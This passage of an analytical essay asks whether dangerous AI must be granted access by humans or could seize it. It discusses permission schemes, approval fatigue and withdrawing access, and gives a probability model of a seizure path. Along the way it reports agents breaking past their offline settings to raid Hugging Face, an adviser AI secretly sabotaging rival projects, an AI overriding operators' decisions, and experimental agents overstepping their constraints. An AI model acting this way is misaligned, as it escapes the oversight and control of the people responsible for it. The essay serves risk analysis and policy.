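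Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose to make dangerous combinations progressively harder to obtain. An agent would start with few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that slowly refills. The price would rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, by the factor

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. If the combination has three parts, one part makes borrowing 1.5 times as expensive and two parts make it three times as expensive. The system refuses the third part at any price. It also remembers what an agent has read, so the agent can't return access to private data and then ask for permission to publish.

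The proposal has a worked example, but nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. It depends on every route to a resource passing through the system that sets the prices, and a login left open in a browser or a key stored on a computer would bypass that system. It would also interfere with ordinary work. The bookkeeper's assistant reads emails from strangers, handles confidential invoices and has a browser that can send data out, and a strict version of the rule would not allow all three in one session.

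Users can also undo the narrowing. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect people to approve broad increases in access to get on with their work, and warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access. They suggest regular reviews to remove unused permissions, and combining related requests so that the owner makes one decision instead of many. In their example, an agent asks to read 22 private projects to summarise one list of issues. The owner sees a single request, which is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts, though the owner still has to read it.

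Narrow permissions make this harder because they produce more requests. If the building firm used a system with Noyan's error rate and gave its assistant twenty tasks a day, four or five tasks would stop for lack of a permission. The bookkeeper would have to grant the permission each time or do the work by hand. Most requests would be legitimate, so the bookkeeper would get used to approving them. Within a few weeks the bookkeeper might leave all the permissions on, and the assistant would have the same broad access as before.

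## Whether the distinction between granting and seizing collapses

A bookkeeper who gets tired of approval prompts and leaves every permission on has granted the assistant something. This may or may not be the grant that an assistant supposedly needs to be dangerous, depending on what "granted" means. The five-step argument uses the word in more than one sense.

### Four meanings of "granted"

In the weakest sense, humans grant anything that would not have happened without a condition they supplied, even by accident. Such conditions include the electricity in a data centre and the internet connection that Anthropic and its partner left open by mistake.

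"Granted" can mean that somebody set a permission so that the software allows an action. It can mean that someone entitled to agree authorised a particular use. Or it can mean that people gave the system standing authority, so that they treat its decisions on some matter as settled until somebody withdraws that authority.

| What humans did | Is it true of an ordinary deployment? | What "danger requires a grant" would then mean |
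|---|---|---|
| Supplied a necessary condition | Always | No AI disaster can happen without something that humans did first |
| Set a permission | Yes, for most of the access the assistant uses | A system is harmless outside its settings |
| Authorised the use | Yes, for the tasks people ask for | A system is harmless unless someone entitled to agree has agreed to what it does |
| Conferred standing authority | Rarely, and usually over small matters | A system is harmless until people treat its decisions as binding |

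Step 1 of the argument, that danger requires a grant, is certainly true only if granting means supplying a condition for the danger. The incidents of July 2026 count against the step if granting means permitting or authorising. OpenAI's agents got past settings that were meant to keep them offline, and nobody with the authority to approve the attack on Hugging Face had done so. The attack did not threaten humanity, but it showed that a system can do things that its settings were meant to prevent and that nobody agreed to.

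The grant view depends on the version about standing authority, which makes a substantive but unproven claim about the world. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki treat delegated authority as only one route to consequential action. A system may also have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, or influence a person who holds the right to decide.

There is good evidence for the early stages of step 2, that a seizure could start from ordinary access, but none yet for the last stage. Steps 3 and 4, that humans supplied the access and do so in nearly every deployment, are true of conditions, mostly true of permissions, and false of standing authority. Step 5, that the distinction between granting and seizing is empty, follows only if "granting" means "supplying a condition" throughout the argument.

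### The dilemma

If supplying a condition for a seizure is enough to count as a grant, then every seizure follows a grant and step 1 is true. But step 1 then doesn't identify a later point at which people could refuse. If the grant is the browser or the mail connection, people could have refused only by doing without the assistant.

Suppose instead that a grant requires standing authority. People can still refuse to give AI systems that authority, and mostly have. But ordinary access would then not count as a grant, so a seizure that began with a browser would be a counterexample to step 1. A defender of the grant view would have to show that such a seizure is impossible or very unlikely, because pointing out who supplied the browser would not be enough.

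The two intermediate meanings, permission and authorisation, don't resolve the dispute. If danger required a permission, a system that broke through its settings could not be dangerous, which is hard to believe after what happened in July. If danger required authorisation, seizure would be harmless by definition, because seizing control means taking it without the agreement of anyone entitled to give it. That would assume the answer to the dispute without arguing for it.

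The dilemma is a problem for the bare form of the grant view and for anyone who answers a takeover story with "but humans gave it internet access". It is less of a problem for the more careful writers on either side, who don't rely on a strict choice between giving and taking. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from "acquiring" dangerous amounts of power, and "acquiring" covers both. In the case Bales sets out for taking takeover seriously, humans will have handed AI systems a great deal of power in military and economic settings, and the systems might then be able to seize more if they could coordinate. Bales guesses, however, that AI won't seek power insatiably.

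Yudkowsky and Soares use the language of giving for a case they regard as a loss of control. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe an AI that is allowed to speak only to Alice and write that it "has been given arms and legs", meaning Alice's. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether anyone meant to give them to the AI.

### Refusing at many points

The most practical defence of the grant view is that access comes in degrees. People who have agreed to let an assistant use a browser can still refuse to let it send mail, release payments or manage other people's accounts. The gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor expect relies on this. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, summarises his related argument that the need for testing may slow progress, because products such as booking agents have to fail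 in real conditions before they improve and people may not want to be the guinea pigs.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees, arguing in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, however careful the others are. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which were slow to use complex prediction models. The group replies that doctors started using chatbots themselves, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital's refusal has less effect if its staff can get the same help on their phones.

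The figure about doctors is good evidence that access spreads past institutions, but it doesn't show that authority does. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes still decides on the treatment. A more serious weakness of this defence is that a system can become more dangerous without any new access. If a developer puts a more capable model into the building firm's assistant, the permissions stay the same and the bookkeeper has nothing new to refuse. The developer could refuse to release the model, but that decision is about capability rather than access. Small grants can also add up across thousands of firms, none of which sees the total.

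### Infrastructure and weapons

Using the word "access" for both a browser and a power grid or missile system hides an important difference, and here the two sides largely agree. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says they all believe that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Its examples include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

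Stix and colleagues consider a deployment high-stakes when a malfunction would have severe effects and would probably spread, because the surroundings are so complex or leave so little time to respond. The system's purpose matters as well as where it is used. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets, although both are military.

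For weapons, the grant view may even be right about authority. Kaj Sotala points out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war. A system with that authority would not need to seize anything to do the same.

A system might influence critical decisions without anyone putting it in charge of them. Sotala imagines a strategy adviser at Google that is officially confined to giving advice. The company does well by following it, grows more powerful and takes increasingly questionable actions at its suggestion. Code that the adviser wrote also secretly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google dominates the world. This doesn't fit well as either granting or seizing, because nobody gave the adviser authority to run Google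 and it never broke out of confinement.

Ordinary and critical access are also hard to tell apart inside an AI company. Stix and colleagues suggest treating AI research and development as high-stakes, along with the military and critical infrastructure. But the access a coding agent needs for this work, such as a shell and a code repository, looks much like what it would have at a firm that makes recipe apps.

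### Withdrawing access while it is still small

People can usually revoke access, as the bookkeeper can by disconnecting the mailbox, so a bad grant need not lead to disaster. If a system has to pass through several stages before it holds anything important, its owners should have several chances to stop it.

The Sienickis accept that switching a system off is often an effective safeguard, but they say it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, working out which components are causing it, having the authority to intervene, and being able to stop those components without creating a greater hazard. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face only days afterwards, when its agents had already downloaded private code.

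Dependence can make access hard to withdraw even when everyone knows how to withdraw it. Suppose the building firm's assistant has handled the invoices for four years, the bookkeeper has retired and nobody else knows which suppliers send their bills late. Disconnecting the assistant still takes a minute, but the firm might then miss two weeks of payments. The Sienickis therefore think the important question is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice. They recommend independent fallback systems and staff who keep the necessary skills.

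The AI Futures Project agrees that control methods are valuable early on, when AI is close to human level, because they gain time. It doubts that they would work against far more capable systems. It argues that ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that usually hold: defenders know who some of their friends are, attackers have limited resources, and no hacker can overturn the legal order that protects the victim. Spy agencies can't rely on all of these assumptions, so they also worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would be more like a foreign intelligence service than an ordinary hacker.

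Whether the comparison applies depends on how capable AI systems become, and the two sides disagree mainly about that. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, were developed and deployed within a decade. They don't expect that to happen. Being able to withdraw access is a real safeguard for assistants whose work people can still check, which is a good reason to keep a manual way of paying suppliers.

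### The guest and the silver

A host who lets a guest into the house has not given the guest the silver. If the guest steals it, being let in explains how the theft was possible but not why it happened, since the other guests were let in too and took nothing. Explaining why requires knowing something about the guest and perhaps the lock on the cabinet.

This is the best reason to reject step 5, and it has some experimental support. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) varied three things about an agent's situation: the pressure to reach its goal, whether the constraints on it had weakened, and whether it had an unsafe action it could carry out. Loss of control rose from 0 to 55 percent when weakened constraints were combined with an available unsafe action, so the opportunity was not enough by itself. Pressure only amplified the effect.

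The researchers then tried the dangerous combination in 250 runs across ten kinds of work. Every task had an approved route that worked, and nobody gave the agents malicious instructions. Results varied considerably by type of work. Agents that managed other people's access rights overstepped in 20 percent of runs, while results were most consistent on tasks such as restoring cloud services after a failure. An experiment of this size can't show that a more capable system would also leave an opportunity alone as long as its constraints were intact.

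The guest example preserves the distinction between granting and seizing, but it doesn't show that danger requires a grant of authority, because the guest took the silver without having any authority over it. People who hold the seizure view can therefore accept the example without changing their position. The host can also be careless without granting any authority, for example by inviting ten thousand strangers to dinner and leaving the silver cabinet unlocked, even if nearly all of them are honest.

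### Predicting when danger begins

The distinction has at least three possible uses, and it doesn't do equally well at all of them. One is to predict danger. For this, a feature is useful only if it is more common among dangerous deployments than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of danger after seeing the feature = odds before × P(feature | dangerous) / P(feature | harmless)

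Suppose every dangerous deployment has internet access, and so do 98 percent of harmless ones. Learning that a deployment has internet access then barely changes the odds that it is dangerous, multiplying them by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Now suppose half of the dangerous deployments can release payments unchecked, but only 1 percent of the harmless ones can. Learning that a deployment can do this multiplies the odds by 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the fact that humans granted access predicts very little, while the kind of access may predict a lot.

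The date of a grant is also a poor guide to when danger begins. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from accident research that examines the actions people take to control a system, and it lists granting an AI access as a potentially unsafe one. In one scenario, the people in charge misunderstand the system. The AI understands the control system better than they do and finds its own way to meet a safety requirement, so it doesn't comply with their decision. An understanding that was accurate when people granted access can be wrong a year later, after three upgrades.

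There may be no single moment when people lose control of AI. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happened. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, outlines the standard case for AI risk before criticising it. In that outline, superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future as its intelligence helps it accrue power and resources. The outline doesn't distinguish between what the AI is given and what it takes. In Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud goes further, discussing how people could lose economic and political leverage without a sudden takeover.

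### Assigning responsibility

The distinction works much better for deciding who is to blame. Investigators can use the four meanings to describe what each person or company did, and ask what each could reasonably have foreseen. If the building firm's assistant sent money to an account of its own, the bookkeeper would have supplied a condition and set a permission. The owner would have authorised invoice checking, but nobody at the firm would have authorised the theft, so "you connected it to the bank" would be a poor defence for the developer.

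People who grant access are more responsible for its misuse if they had reason to expect it. A host who knows that a guest has stolen from three other houses is partly to blame for leaving the silver out. Similarly, a developer that has seen its model invent identities in tests is more responsible for what the model does with an open internet connection than a customer who has read only the sales page.

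*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, and that danger to civilisation therefore comes from human misuse. But a person can be responsible for something an AI did without instructions, as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. People who blame humans can also be pessimists about AI. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side worried about companies or states using concentrated AI power to control whole populations.

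The four meanings help less when many small grants add up, as with the 10,000 ledgers, because they show what each firm granted but not who should have been watching the total.

### Choosing what to restrict

The distinction is useful but incomplete for someone deciding what to restrict. Permissions are the easiest thing to change, because a company can switch off the sending function the same day. Standing authority is a better target for a law about power grids or courts, but a ban on authority alone would not cover a system that controls a grid through engineers who follow all its advice. Limiting only permissions would not cover Sotala's adviser either.

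The joint statement's rule against autonomous control of critical systems is mainly about what people hand over. A second rule is to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This rule also covers seizures, because people applying it have to ask what the system could do with its access, including anything it might take. It is much harder to apply, because somebody has to know how capable the system is.

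On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Cotra describes a drawback of restricting AI systems. The leading AI companies plan to rely increasingly on these systems for safety work itself. Checking everything the systems produce slows progress, but if people stop checking before they have good reason to trust the results, she says, they "hand the AIs the power to take over". In her example, the dangerous grant is the decision to stop checking, even if it comes with no new access or formal transfer of authority.

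*AI 2027* doesn't support restricting AI this way forever. A footnote to the joint statement says that its authors might support giving AI systems important responsibilities once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. They think the world is not close to that.

### Measuring the gap

One could measure how far the access people have given AI is from the control they fear, instead of asking whether control was granted or seized. A small gap would be a warning regardless of who caused it. The closest published idea is the Sienickis' comparison of AI's capabilities with society's capacity to control it, but they say that neither quantity has an agreed scale and use the difference only as shorthand.

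The measure would need a definite endpoint. "Control" could mean that a copy of a model keeps running for a month after its developer tries to stop it, or that a group of systems can block payments across a country. Stix and colleagues offer a scale for the harm, though not for the control. They convert the estimated cost of a scenario into a score,

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

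so that a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A fraudulent payment of $50,000 would score about 32, and a loss of $1.4 billion, which is the threshold they use for an event of national importance in the United States, scores about 62. They acknowledge that economic cost may not be the perfect measure. It would also miss a system that had gained control and not yet used it.

With an endpoint fixed, a gap could be the number of orders of magnitude between an ordinary deployment and that outcome:

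gap = −log₁₀(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Each p is the chance that one link in the path succeeds, given that the earlier links did. The table lists invented values of p for the five links of a seizure, for one deployment over a year.

| Link | Chance if the earlier links succeed | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Initial channel | Certain | 0 |
| Action outside the task's scope | 1 in 50 | 1.7 |
| New account or resource | 1 in 10 | 1 |
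| Persistence after the task | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Control that humans cannot withdraw | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Whole path | 1 in 500 million | 8.7 |

With 100 million such deployments, the expected number of seizures would be 0.2 a year. If users loosened their permissions and the chance of getting a new resource rose to 1 in 2, the gap would shrink to 8.0 and the expected number would rise to 1 a year. If nobody changed a setting but a new model was ten times as likely to persist, the gap would shrink to 7.7 and the expected number would rise to 2 a year. The measure therefore lets us compare a new grant and a new capability on the same scale, which we cannot do by asking only whether access was granted or seized.

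Somebody would have to measure quite a lot to fill in the table honestly:

- what the system can do with the access it has, and what further access it could obtain
- how often it acts outside its task when it has the opportunity
- whether its constraints hold over a long task, since *The Missing Boundary* found that an opportunity did little without weakened constraints
- how quickly people notice a problem, and whether they could manage without the system while they fix it
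- how many deployments use the same model, and whether they would fail or act together

The last link in the path is the hardest to estimate because there are no cases to count. Two people who agreed about everything else would get total gaps of 5.7 and 13.7 orders of magnitude if one put its chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates in general because AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that people plan for nuclear war under similar uncertainty, and cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one differed by a factor of ten. That is a fair reply about planning, but the two totals here differ by a factor of 100 million, so the total would mostly reflect what the person estimating it already believed.

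The earlier links are easier to measure, and people could track them without agreeing on the last one. Before each upgrade, a developer could run the same tests with the permissions that ordinary customers use, and publish how often the model obtained an account or a resource that nobody had set aside for it. If that rate doubled, the gap would have narrowed for every customer, including a building firm that hadn't changed its settings in a year.
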